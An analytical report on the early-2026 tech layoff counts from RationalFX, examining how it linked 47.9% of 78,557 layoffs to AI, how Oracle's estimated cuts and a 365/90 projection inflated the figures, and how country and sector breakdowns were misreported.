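# The 78,557 tech layoffs of early 2026 and how many were due to AI

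## What was reported in April 2026

In early April 2026 Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication in English, reported that technology companies worldwide had laid off 78,557 people between January 1 and April 1. It linked 37,638 of those layoffs, or 47.9%, to artificial intelligence and the automation of office work, and reported that 76.7% of the total were in the United States. The numbers came from RationalFX, a London currency business that also publishes counts of job cuts. Technology sites soon repeated them, including Tom's Hardware in *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026) and TechSpot (2026). Some people took the 47.9% as evidence that AI was already doing the dismissed employees' work. Others thought that employers were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or were dismissing people to help pay for data centers.

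Despite its numbers, the article opened cautiously, saying that the true impact of AI on employment "is yet to be felt", as quoted in Ben's Bites' *RationalFX* (2026), an entry on a news-sharing site. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both present Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, as Nikkei's main source. Hodjat doubted that the cuts reflected real productivity gains, called AI a scapegoat in some cases, and expected such gains to take another six months to a year. Hodjat had a commercial interest in the subject, since Cognizant sells outsourced labor, and TweakTown quotes Hodjat arguing that businesses still need a service company to make AI systems work for them.

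One of the four headline figures, the American share of layoffs, is slightly wrong. ITEdgeNews (2026) printed RationalFX's press release, which reports 59,510 layoffs at 54 companies in the United States and gives this as 76.7% of the total. The correct share of 78,557 is 75.8%. The difference, about 740 jobs, is too small to matter, but it suggests that the outlets repeating the percentage did not check the calculation.

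The first quarter of 2026 had many layoffs but was not a record in RationalFX's own series. The firm estimates that tech layoffs peaked at about 430,000 in 2023, when companies were undoing their pandemic hiring. It counted over 280,000 in 2024, according to ITEdgeNews. *2025 global tech sector layoffs surpass 200k* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported the firm's total for 2025 as 244,851. RationalFX linked 69,840 of the 2025 layoffs, or 28.5%, to AI. The average quarter had about 107,500 layoffs in 2023 and 61,200 in 2025, and the first quarter of 2026 was about 28% above the 2025 average. AI-linked layoffs grew much faster than the total, with more than half as many in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. RationalFX also projected 318,592 layoffs for all of 2026. That figure is the quarter's daily average multiplied by 365, so it counts one very large cut in March as if it would recur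 every three months.

### RationalFX

RationalFX started as a cheaper way to send money abroad. Its two founders launched it before smartphones existed, as the UK's first online foreign exchange service, according to fDi Intelligence's *RationalFX stays on the money for foreign exchange*. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, announced in *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* that the company that ran the service had entered special administration, an insolvency procedure for payment firms, on November 29, 2023, after its directors concluded that it was insolvent. The High Court judge Mellor (2025) recounted in *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited (in Special Administration), Re* that the directors had tried to sell the business as a going concern, found no buyer, and saw no option but to stop trading. The administrators' firm, Interpath, gave customers contact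 addresses at rationalfx.com, which ties the name and the web domain to the failed company.

Layoff reports under the RationalFX name came out after the collapse. In March 2026 a Manila Times story, carried by Newswav as *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026), described RationalFX as a London-based foreign exchange and financial research firm. It is unclear which company now operates under the name. The April release quotes an analyst, Alan Cohen, but gives no details of an owner.

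The insolvency has little bearing on whether the count is right. Adding up layoff announcements takes no licence or privileged access, and RationalFX put its raw data online, where anyone can compare it with what the companies announced. The firm's motive deserves more attention, because a widely quoted number brings a currency business publicity. The release offers the data and graphics to anyone who credits and links to the original source. Such links bring visitors and tend to raise a site in search results. RationalFX put out at least five sets of layoff figures between early January and early April 2026. African Eye Report's *2025’s AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026) reproduces the firm's text, including the sender's covering words, "I am sharing our report".

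An arrangement like this rewards large totals and topical causes. The AI figure therefore deserves close scrutiny, because deciding whether a layoff is related to AI takes far more judgment than counting it. Invented layoffs would be easy to catch, so the arrangement is no reason to suspect RationalFX of making them up.

### Layoffs, announcements and headcount

RationalFX publishes a layoff tracker, a private count of job cuts compiled from company announcements, press reports and official notices. It says it drew on two other trackers, Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp, as well as the news site TechCrunch and WARN notices. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give these notices before a mass layoff or closure, generally 60 days ahead.

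Because companies give advance notice of layoffs, a quarterly total can include jobs that end in a later quarter. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026), published on August 10, described cuts in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue that were to take effect on October 5. A tracker that counts layoffs by announcement date would include those 133 jobs in the third quarter, although the employees would stay on the payroll until the fourth.

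An announced job cut is a reduction that an employer or the press has made public. The employer may carry it out later, in part, or not at all. Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) calls such figures "job-cut plans". RationalFX was less careful and said in its release that 78,557 tech workers "have lost their jobs", although it compiled the number from announcements made since the start of the year. Some of those workers would still have been employed on April 1.

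A company may not shrink even if it carries out a layoff in full. Headcount, the number of people a company employs on a given date, also depends on hiring and resignations. Suppose a company starts the year with 10,000 employees, lays off 1,000, loses another 600 to resignation and retirement, and hires 1,800. A tracker records 1,000 layoffs, but the company ends the year with 10,200 employees. If a second company of the same size lays off nobody but stops hiring, and 800 people leave, it shrinks by 8% without appearing in any layoff tracker.

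The April figures could overstate or understate AI's effect on employment. Tom's Hardware noted that IBM had reportedly tripled its entry-level hiring in 2026, but layoff trackers don't subtract such hiring from their totals. RationalFX cited unnamed analysts who expected employers to quietly refill many of the AI-linked jobs, often offshore and at lower pay. If they do, the original employees have still lost their jobs, but the number of people doing the work has fallen by less than 37,638, perhaps by much less. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer people, however, a layoff tracker will miss most of its effect.

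### Three meanings of an AI-linked layoff

An AI-linked layoff is a job cut that a tracker has tagged as connected with AI. The employer, a journalist or the tracker's own staff may have made that connection, and the tag doesn't establish that AI caused the cut. The tag also covers decisions that have little in common.

A hypothetical software company dismisses 100 of its 1,000 programmers and announces that it is reorganizing around AI. Employing those 100 programmers cost $20 million a year.

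By one description, the company's AI tools already write and test the updates that the 100 workers it laid off used to write. The remaining 900 check the results, and customers get as many updates as before. This is replacement, and the company has no reason to hire the 100 back unless it wants to produce more.

In another scenario, the tools help a little but can't do the work of the people who were cut. Managers make an anticipatory cut because they have seen impressive demonstrations and expect the tools to be good enough within a year. In the meantime, the remaining 900 employees work longer hours or updates are delayed. If the tools don't improve as expected, the company will have to start hiring again.

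The company might instead be reallocating money, dismissing programmers because it has committed to spending $20 million a year on computing capacity. That decision doesn't depend on whether AI can program, and the company might equally have dismissed 100 people in sales. The programmers' updates may simply stop. If the spending on AI later falls, the money for programmers could return.

AI may also have had nothing to do with the layoffs. In what is called AI washing, a company that hired too many programmers in 2021, and would have dismissed 100 of them anyway, blames AI because investors prefer that explanation to overstaffing.

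A tracker that relies on the announcement would attribute 100 layoffs to AI in each case. On the day of the dismissals, an outsider has little evidence to distinguish the cases. That evidence comes later, from whether output holds up, whether the company rehires, and how its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) changes relative to its payroll. Real cuts can also have mixed causes, as when a manager expects AI to do the work next year and needs money for computing this year.

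### From "attributed to AI" to "due to AI"

RationalFX's release attributes the 37,638 layoffs "directly or indirectly to AI implementation and workflow automation". That wording could cover replacement, anticipatory cuts and reallocation. Some outlets kept it, including The Standard CIO (2026), a Spanish-language publication that used the equivalent phrase in an April 7 article based on RationalFX's figures. Index.vn (2026), a Vietnamese site that retold the Nikkei article at length, also kept "directly or indirectly", although its opening sentence describes AI as "cited as responsible" for roughly half of the cuts. TechSpot wrote that the jobs were "tied to" automation and AI.

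Other outlets dropped the qualification. On April 8 Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying that almost 50% of the affected positions were "cut due to AI". The body of the story restored the word "attributed" but gave the cause as "the reduced need for human workers because of AI and workflow automation". That claim is much narrower than RationalFX's, because it covers replacement but not employers who still need the work done and want to spend the salaries on something else. TweakTown wrote that the job losses were "directly linked" to AI, omitting "indirectly", and then observed that expected productivity gains might lie behind many of them, which is the anticipatory reading. TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) gave two readings. It called the sharp increase the likely result of "AI being used to replace or reduce the need for human roles",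 then relayed Nikkei's suggestion that the cuts could free up money for companies' AI plans.

Later reports built on earlier ones. AlgeriaTech repeated "cut due to AI" and cited Tom's Hardware, which put its claim three steps from RationalFX. The CSR Journal's *Tech Industry Faces Nearly 80,000 Layoffs Amid Rising AI Adoption* (2026) described the 78,557 job cuts as "officially recorded", though no government had recorded them.

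Six months earlier, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) covered a previous count, apparently also from RationalFX, of 50,184 layoffs related to the implementation of AI and automation tools. The headline likewise changed the description, to layoffs "related to AI replacing workers".

RationalFX shares responsibility for this with headline writers, because its own language was loose. In the same release, it calls the cuts at the software company Oracle, which make up about two-thirds of the AI-linked total, "entirely AI-driven", then explains that they reflect a shift of resources into automation and AI infrastructure, which would make them at least partly reallocation. A reader who saw only the first phrase would reasonably have pictured software doing the work of 25,254 people. Cohen, RationalFX's analyst, did not claim this, and described the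 automated systems as in many cases "still far from ready to replace" human labor.

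## How RationalFX counted layoffs and linked them to AI

RationalFX's April release lists its sources in one sentence and refers readers to a full report for the method. The firm has published editions of that report since early 2025. Cohen's *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025), the February edition, explains the method, and Electronics Media's *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (2025) reproduces a summer edition with nearly the same explanation.

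### Building the total

RationalFX started with TrueUp, a job portal for technology workers that also lists layoffs, and collected well over a thousand announcements for 2024 from it. It then searched TechCrunch, Layoffs.fyi and several state databases of WARN notices. It added up the cuts at each company, assigned the total to the country where the company is headquartered, and ranked the companies and countries.

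These four sources overlap a good deal. The same cut can appear as a rumor, then as a company announcement, then as WARN notices in several states. RationalFX doesn't explain how it identifies these duplicates. Most of its large entries are round numbers, though, which suggests that it took them from announcements and didn't add the notices to them.

RationalFX defines technology broadly. Its 2024 list includes the carmaker Tesla and the Turkish food delivery app Getir, and its 2025 list includes Northvolt, a bankrupt Swedish battery manufacturer. It also counts layoffs loosely. For Intel, the largest entry of 2025, RationalFX took the 108,900 people the company employed at the end of 2024, subtracted the 75,000 it planned to employ a year later, and recorded the difference, a planned headcount change of 33,900, as layoffs. The chipmaker STMicroelectronics planned to cut 5,000 jobs over three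 years, but *More than 166,000 tech jobs lost so far in 2025* (Jones, 2025) reproduces a RationalFX ranking that puts all 5,000 in 2025. RationalFX also counted 9,500 layoffs at the German software company SAP, though it noted that SAP had offered some of those people other positions.

RationalFX's Cohen has acknowledged that the most comprehensive sources are American and that Western media rarely cover mass layoffs in China, where information is hard to confirm. ITPro's *Tech layoffs have already topped 26,000 in 2025* (2025) included this caveat, but the April release doesn't. The "global" total covers only layoffs that reached a few mostly American, English-language sources.

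The ten largest companies account for 74% of the total for the first quarter of 2026, so mistakes in small entries hardly matter. The result depends mostly on the layoff counts for a few companies and on whether RationalFX tagged those layoffs as AI-linked.

### The AI tag

Neither of the 2025 explanations gives a rule for deciding whether a layoff is related to AI. The April release adds only that the link may be direct or indirect. However, RationalFX has published lists of AI-linked layoffs by company, which show a good deal about how it applied that label.

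RationalFX appears to tag each round of cuts as a whole, rather than divide it between AI and other causes. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced 12,000 cuts in July 2025. In its summer report, RationalFX relayed the view of the TCS chief executive, K. Krithivasan, that these were "not just a result of AI implementation" and were part of a larger transformation. Yet all 12,000 were on the firm's list of AI-related layoffs for 2025, which African Eye Report printed in January 2026. Different rounds at the same company can be tagged differently. The software company Salesforce cut about 1,000 jobs in February 2025 and 4,000 in September, and the list includes only the 4,000. To divide a round, RationalFX would need to know how much AI contributed, which companies seldom publish.

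RationalFX did not apply the tag consistently. It tagged the 14,000 jobs that Amazon cut in October 2025 because Amazon was speeding up its use of AI. Amazon was presumably still doing so when it announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026, but RationalFX left almost all of those untagged. *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026* (Sherman, 2026) includes the firm's March list of companies with AI-linked layoffs. The eight companies listed account for 9,198 of the 9,238 AI-linked layoffs at that point, leaving only 40 for all other companies. Newswav reported that Amazon's management said the January cuts were meant to simplify reporting lines, speed up decisions and increase efficiency. RationalFX may have accepted those reasons, but it didn't explain why it treated the October cuts differently.

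In January, RationalFX cited Meta's plan to cut about 1,500 jobs as an example of AI-driven layoffs continuing into 2026, but those jobs can't be in the March AI count either. In February, the firm attributed European layoffs, led by 1,900 in Sweden and 1,700 in the Netherlands, primarily to "cost-cutting initiatives and AI implementation", according to IT Edge News (2026). But its worldwide count of AI-linked layoffs that month was 1,430, fewer than the total layoffs in either country.

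RationalFX's description of the tag also changed from one release to the next.

| Release | Layoffs counted | AI-linked | Share | How RationalFX described the AI-linked cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 166,387 | 37,702 | 22.7% | "directly related" to implementing AI and automation tools |
| January 2026 (for all of 2025) | 244,851 | 69,840 | 28.5% | due to restructuring and "the expanding use of AI" |
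| February 2026 | 30,700 | 1,430 | 4.7% | "confirmed" |
| March 9, 2026 | 45,363 | 9,238 | 20.4% | linked directly to AI, automation or related restructuring |
| April 2026 | 78,557 | 37,638 | 47.9% | attributed "directly or indirectly" to AI and workflow automation |

The February figure was a minimum based on confirmed cases, while the April figure could include layoffs with almost any connection to AI. RationalFX didn't state in any release that its criterion had changed, and the wording may simply have varied with the writer. Either way, the shares in the last three rows aren't comparable enough to show how quickly AI was spreading.

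RationalFX has given reasons to expect errors in both directions. In September 2025 it wrote that many companies were replacing employees with AI but "few would publicly admit it". If that is right, a count based on announcements will miss real cases. In April it wrote that companies' talk of a shift to AI-assisted operations was becoming harder to take "entirely at face value". If companies are exaggerating, the count includes cuts that AI didn't cause. RationalFX called the September figure an estimate but gave no method for correcting for companies that conceal or exaggerate AI's role.

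### From 20% to 47.9% in three weeks

Between the March 9 and April editions, the total rose by 33,194 and the AI-linked count by 28,400, or 86% as much. Some of the 28,400 were layoffs already in the March total that RationalFX had not yet linked to AI. The March total included 650 layoffs at the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, but the March AI count could not have included them. By April, RationalFX was linking every Australian layoff to AI, including Telstra's. Without those 650, the AI-linked share of the newly counted layoffs is at most 84%.

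Oracle accounts for most of the increase. Its entry rose from 254 layoffs in March to 25,254 in April, and RationalFX labeled all of them AI-linked both times. The additional 25,000 make up 88% of the rise in AI-linked layoffs and 75% of the rise in total layoffs. At all other companies combined, the total rose by 8,194 and the AI-linked count by 3,400.

The Australian companies Atlassian, Telstra and Envato account for 2,450 of those 3,400 added AI-linked layoffs. Meta may account for most of the rest. Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026) reproduces the April edition of a count very similar to RationalFX's, published by TradingPlatforms, a British firm that connects customers with brokers. That edition links 900 of roughly 2,400 layoffs at Meta to AI. If RationalFX did the same, about 50 of the added layoffs remain unexplained.

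Oracle sent its layoff notices on March 31, the last day of the quarter. If RationalFX had ended its count a day earlier, with everything else the same, the AI-linked share would have been about 24%.

The AI-linked total for 2025 had changed in a similar way, growing by 32,138 between September and the final count for the year. Layoff rounds at Amazon (14,000), the consulting firm Accenture (11,000) and the computer maker HP (6,000) add up to 31,000. None of these rounds appears in the September ranking, though each was large enough to be included. A decision about one big employer can therefore change the AI share more than dozens of smaller employers do.

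### Where the 25,254 came from

Oracle's entry looks exact, but RationalFX probably got it by adding a bank's estimate to an old filing.

The last three digits match the total from a set of layoff notices Oracle filed in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Oracle cuts over 200 jobs in California as earnings release nears* reported in September 2025 that Oracle had filed WARN notices for 187 jobs in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, or 254 in all, with the cuts to take effect on November 3, 2025. Outlook Business' *Oracle's Global Layoff Drive Continues; Hundreds of Jobs Cut Across US Cities* gave the same numbers at about the same time. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* reported the same figures for the same cities as if they were new, citing another website. That story, or one like it, would explain how 254 layoffs from 2025 got into a count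 for 2026.

These layoffs belong in 2025 by both the date they were announced and the date the jobs ended. RationalFX may have counted them twice, since its September 2025 release already listed more than 3,000 layoffs at Oracle in August and September. The number is small next to 78,557, but the error suggests that nobody compared the news story with the original notices, which are public.

The other 25,000 is the midpoint of a range of 20,000 to 30,000 from the investment bank TD Cowen, which was analyzing how Oracle might pay for data centers. Capacity's *Could Oracle cut 30,000 jobs to fund AI data centre growth?* (2026) covered the bank's research note on February 2, two months before the dismissals. TD Cowen estimated that Oracle's contract with OpenAI could require $156 billion of capital spending, and that layoffs might free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. In March, BenefitsPRO's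 *Oracle's potential mass layoff signals an AI trade-off* (2026) reported that Oracle, which had 162,000 employees, was evaluating cuts on that scale but would neither confirm nor deny them.

When the layoffs came, journalists reported the same range. The Next Web (2026) reported that employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and elsewhere had received termination emails, that Oracle had not confirmed a total, and that TD Cowen's estimate was 20,000 to 30,000. Official notices were little help in establishing the total. RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026) cited one for 491 employees in Washington state, and US notices would not cover staff in India or Mexico.

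RationalFX has not said that it used the midpoint, so this remains an inference, but another tracker's figure makes it more likely. Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) presents data from Skillsyncer, which put Oracle's layoffs at 30,254, the same 254 plus the top of TD Cowen's range. It's hard to think of another reason why two counts of the same event would differ by exactly 5,000.

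The estimate may still have been roughly right. *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Oracle's headcount fell by about 21,000 in the year to May 31, 2026, although that figure also reflects hiring, resignations and the 2025 layoffs. TradingPlatforms was still using 25,254 in an analysis dated June 26 (HR Dive, 2026), almost three months after this guess about the size of a possible layoff began circulating as an actual count.

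### What happens if Oracle or Amazon is treated differently

The "entirely AI-driven" label for Oracle's cuts was RationalFX's own interpretation. According to The Next Web, the termination emails referred to a broader organizational change. TradingPlatforms also linked the same 25,254 layoffs to AI, but it said that they did not result from AI replacing workers at scale and that Oracle was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure. That link depends on Oracle shifting its spending toward AI, so someone measuring how much work AI has taken over could reasonably leave those layoffs out.

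RationalFX can't have counted all of Amazon's 16,000 layoffs as AI-linked, because only 12,384 AI-linked layoffs remain after subtracting Oracle's. Subtracting those at the other companies on its March list and the Australian ones added in April leaves at most 990 for Amazon, and probably far fewer. Yet Amazon was also spending heavily on AI, and TradingPlatforms reported that the company planned up to $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If RationalFX counted Oracle's layoffs as AI-linked because Oracle was diverting money to data centers, it's not obvious why it didn't count most of Amazon's.

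The table shows how the share changes under different treatments. The rows that tag Amazon assume that RationalFX had tagged none of its cuts.

| Treatment | AI-linked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As RationalFX published it | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Oracle removed from both columns | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23.2% |
| Oracle in the total but untagged | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |
| Oracle and Amazon both tagged | 53,638 | 78,557 | 68.3% |
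| Amazon tagged, Oracle untagged | 28,384 | 78,557 | 36.1% |
| Oracle at the low end of TD Cowen's range | 32,638 | 73,557 | 44.4% |
| Oracle at the high end of TD Cowen's range | 42,638 | 83,557 | 51.0% |

Using either end of the bank's range for how many people Oracle dismissed changes the AI-linked share by less than four percentage points. Tagging Oracle's layoffs as AI-related has a much larger effect, raising the share by 32 points, and not tagging Amazon's lowers it by about 20.

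The 23.2% is probably the most useful figure for comparing periods, because it excludes Oracle's exceptional layoffs from both the AI-linked count and the total. It is close to the 20.4% of early March, which suggests that little changed at other companies during the month. The 15.8% is the share of all the quarter's layoffs that RationalFX would have linked to AI if it had rejected the argument about Oracle. It isn't an estimate of the share of jobs that AI replaced, because the remaining 12,384 layoffs also have mixed causes. Pinterest, for example, cut 675 jobs while moving money into AI products. Even Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools could now do work that used to need large teams, was also removing management layers and overlapping roles, according to the March report.

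A broad rule would probably give a share near the 68.3%, or higher. TradingPlatforms eventually moved toward such a rule. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that by July TradingPlatforms was counting 17,094 cuts at Amazon as AI-linked, and cites chief executive Andy Jassy's view that generative AI will ultimately shrink the company's corporate workforce. Jassy's view is a prediction about future staffing, so it is weak evidence about why Amazon made the January cuts.

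In its release, as IT Edge News printed it, RationalFX warned that the AI figure was "heavily skewed by Oracle". The warning appears in one of the last bullet points, well below the statement that AI accounted for close to half of all tech job losses. Anyone with the release could have quickly calculated the 23.2%, but RationalFX didn't do so itself.

### The year-end projection

The projection of 318,592 layoffs for 2026 is 78,557 × 365/90, or about 873 layoffs a day for a year. Cohen's June 2025 edition of *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* shows the same calculation for 2025, using the 90,471 layoffs by May 20, or 646 a day, to project 235,871 by the end of December.

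The method worked well in 2025. RationalFX's final count was 244,851. Its June projection was less than 4% too low, and a late July projection of 242,713 was within 1%. Both used many more days of data than the April 2026 projection and depended less on the largest cuts. Intel and Panasonic made up 35% of the layoffs behind the June 2025 projection, while Oracle and Amazon made up 53% of those in the first quarter of 2026.

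The formula repeats Oracle's single morning of dismissals every 90 days, so the projection includes about 102,400 layoffs at Oracle alone (25,254 × 365/90). That is 63% of the 162,000 people who worked there before the cuts.

The timing also inflated the forecast. A day earlier, on March 30, without the 25,000 layoffs and with one day fewer to divide by, the same formula would have given about 219,600, or 99,000 fewer.

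An alternative is to count Oracle's layoffs once and project only the other 53,303 over the full year at their daily rate. This gives 216,173 for the rest of the industry and 241,427 with Oracle included, slightly below the total for 2025. RationalFX's forecast that 2026 would far exceed 2025 thus depended on more cuts as large as Oracle's. Such cuts were possible, and counting Oracle once leaves them out. Ninety days is too short a period to show how often layoffs that large occur, so a range of roughly 240,000 to 320,000 would have been fairer than a single exact figure. By the middle of the year, TradingPlatforms used the same method and projected a lower total of 290,842, according to Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026).

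## Where the cuts fell by country, sector and company

Oracle, Amazon and the payments company Block account for 58% of the 78,557 layoffs. The company and country figures below come from RationalFX's April release, as IT Edge News printed it.

| Company | Business | Country in RationalFX's list | Layoffs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | United States | 25,254 | 32.1% |
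| Amazon | E-commerce and cloud computing | United States | 16,000 | 20.4% |
| Block | Payments | United States | 4,000 | 5.1% |
| Meta | Social media | United States | 2,200 | 2.8% |
| WiseTech Global | Logistics software | Australia | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| ams OSRAM | Chips, sensors and lighting | Austria | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Ericsson | Telecom equipment | Sweden | 1,900 | 2.4% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | 1,700 | 2.2% |
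| Atlassian | Workplace software | Australia | 1,600 | 2.0% |
| CoverMyMeds | Prescription software | United States | 1,500 | 1.9% |

Companies outside the top ten made much smaller cuts. RationalFX counted 54 American companies, and the 49 outside the top ten laid off 10,556 people in total, or about 215 each.

Ranking companies by number of layoffs also moves big employers up the list. Block laid off a sixth as many people as Oracle, but that was nearly 40% of its workforce, according to IT Edge News' *Cloud and SaaS companies account for 28,000 of April's 80,000 tech layoffs* (2026). Oracle's 25,254 layoffs would be about 16% of its 162,000 employees. Atlassian and ams OSRAM each planned to cut about 10% of their staff, ASML about 4% and Ericsson about 2%.

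### The country figures

| Country | Layoffs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59,510 | 75.8% |
| Australia | 4,450 | 5.7% |
| Austria | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| Sweden | 1,938 | 2.5% |
| Netherlands | 1,700 | 2.2% |
| India | 1,620 | 2.1% |
| Israel | 1,539 | 2.0% |
| Singapore | 1,196 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,050 | 1.3% |
| Spain | 750 | 1.0% |
| France | 259 | 0.3% |
| Czech Republic | 250 | 0.3% |
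| Germany | 200 | 0.3% |
| China | 150 | 0.2% |
| Japan | 70 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | under 0.1% |
| No country named | 1,870 | 2.4% |

The last row is RationalFX's total minus the layoffs in the countries it named in the release. Argentina and the British Virgin Islands, which together had 179 layoffs in the firm's February list, may account for some of the difference.

RationalFX didn't explain why it gave the American share as 76.7%. The 59,510 American layoffs would be 76.7% of about 77,590, so the percentage and the count may come from slightly different versions of the spreadsheet. IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026) reports figures from TradingPlatforms' similar count that are consistent, with over 61,000 American layoffs making up "nearly 77 per cent" of about 80,000. A stale or mismatched number therefore seems more likely than a different definition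 of an American layoff, but this is a guess.

The American share also varies a lot between editions. It was 80% in early February, when Amazon made up more than half of the count, 68% in early March, and 75.8% in April, after Oracle's layoffs. Without Oracle, the April share would be 64.3%.

### Headquarters and workplaces

RationalFX sorts companies by the location of their headquarters, but it hasn't described the results consistently. In a February statement that TechNode Global (2026) reported, it said 24,600 layoffs "came from U.S.-based tech companies". In its longer report from the same month, which African Eye Report reproduced in *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026), it described the same 24,600 as "occurring in the United States". By April, Tom's Hardware was reporting that more than 76% of the affected positions were in the US.

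RationalFX's individual entries usually assign layoffs to the employer's home country, wherever the workers were. The firm credited Seattle with 16,590 "employees affected worldwide", nearly all of them Amazon's. It put the British Virgin Islands among the ten most affected countries because Polygon, a blockchain company based there, cut 60 jobs. For 2025, it had attributed more than 170,000 layoffs to American companies "across both domestic and offshore operations", in the words of a Network World article quoted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025* (2026). Dayanand (2026), in *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026. Worst hit countries revealed*, noted that Seattle's total largely reflected companies with headquarters there, but still took the city figures as a sign that established technology hubs were being hit hardest.

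The clearest error is Austria, which RationalFX ranked first in Europe with 2,000 layoffs, all at ams OSRAM. When ams OSRAM (2026) announced the cuts in February, it expected them to affect about 2,000 employees, roughly half of them in Europe. *Osram, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), a database entry from the EU agency Eurofound, puts the other half in Asia. The company's chief executive, Aldo Kamper, said Austria would be spared, according to trend.at's *ams-Osram schloss Sensorgeschäft-Deal mit Infineon ab* (2026). If Kamper was right, the figure for Austria should be zero.

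Some of those jobs are in Germany, where ams OSRAM has its second headquarters. Eurofound describes production moving from Regensburg to Asia, large reductions at Herbrechtingen, and the closure of a plant in Schwabmünchen with 270 jobs. That is more than the 200 layoffs RationalFX recorded for all of Germany. The program runs until 2029, so many of the 2,000 people would have kept their jobs well past the first quarter of 2026.

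The errors for ASML and Ericsson are smaller. ASML (2026) told staff that most of its cuts would be in the Netherlands and some in the United States, and Eurofound's *ASM Lithography (ASML), Internal restructuring in Netherlands* (2026) counts 1,500 of the 1,700 as Dutch. The 1,700 is also a net figure, because ASML planned to remove more positions than that and create new engineering jobs, which some of the affected employees could take. Ericsson (2026) notified the Swedish employment service of about 1,600 possible cuts in Sweden, while RationalFX recorded 1,900 for the company and assigned them all to Sweden. Ericsson said it would keep looking for efficiencies elsewhere but would not announce them separately, so a tracker that relies on announcements will probably miss those cuts.

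Taken together, about 2,500 of the 5,638 layoffs that RationalFX recorded for Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands were planned for other countries.

The American share depends far more on Oracle. Business Today's *Tech layoffs 2026* (2026) reported that Oracle had laid off about 30,000 people, roughly 12,000 of them in India. Oracle has not confirmed either number. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) cited the company's annual filing, which lists about 49,000 employees in the United States and 92,000 abroad at the end of May, and said it was unclear how many of those who left had worked in the US.

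The Indian figure is at least plausible for a company with almost two-thirds of its staff outside the United States. However, it is part of a total of 30,000 layoffs, and RationalFX used 25,254. Applying the same 40% share would put about 10,100 of RationalFX's Oracle layoffs in India. The table shows how this would change the American share if RationalFX's country figures for every other company stayed the same.

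| Treatment of Oracle's 25,254 layoffs | US layoffs | US share of 78,557 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the United States, as published | 59,510 | 75.8% |
| 40% in India | 49,408 | 62.9% |
| 12,000 in India | 47,510 | 60.5% |
| Divided like Oracle's remaining workforce, 35% in the US | 43,032 | 54.8% |

Adding the 12,000 Oracle dismissals raises India's total from 1,620 to 13,620, which would make it the second most affected country by a wide margin. TradingPlatforms never made this correction. In late June, almost three months after the dismissals, it still counted only 2,577 layoffs in India, according to HR Dive.

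A US share of 55% to 63% therefore seems more realistic than 76%, but it may still be too high. Amazon, Meta and Block also employ people abroad. Dayanand writes that Amazon gave US-based staff 90 days to look for another job inside the company, which suggests that the January cuts reached other countries too. Counting jobs by location would also add some to the US total, including about 200 at ASML and some at Atlassian, which has many American employees.

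### Sectors

RationalFX didn't break down its April total by sector in the release, but TradingPlatforms did for its own count of 80,117. The two counts have the same figures for the largest companies except Meta. The last column uses the company figures given above, with TradingPlatforms' 2,400 for Meta.

| Sector | Companies | Layoffs | Share of 80,117 | Largest employer's part of the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
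| Cloud and business software | 6 | 28,390 | 35.4% | Oracle, 89% |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 6 | 18,769 | 23.4% | Amazon, 85% |
| Blockchain and crypto | 9 | 4,499 | 5.6% | Block, 89% |
| Hardware and electronics | 7 | 4,213 | 5.3% | ams OSRAM, 47% |
| Telecommunications | 3 | 2,943 | 3.7% | Ericsson, 65% |
| Social media | 3 | 2,897 | 3.6% | Meta, 83% |
| Logistics | 1 | 2,000 | 2.5% | WiseTech, 100% |
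| Healthcare technology | 3 | 1,641 | 2.0% | CoverMyMeds, 91% |
| Video games | 8 | 1,614 | 2.0% | not given |
| Electric vehicles | 3 | 1,520 | 1.9% | not given |
| Other sectors | not given | 11,631 | 14.5% | not given |

Most of these rows largely reflect layoffs at a single company. The five cloud companies besides Oracle laid off only 3,136 people, so the first row isn't evidence that cloud companies in general were shrinking. Excluding Oracle, Amazon and Block, hardware is the largest named sector, with 12% of the remaining layoffs, and most of the hardware layoffs were at ams OSRAM and ASML.

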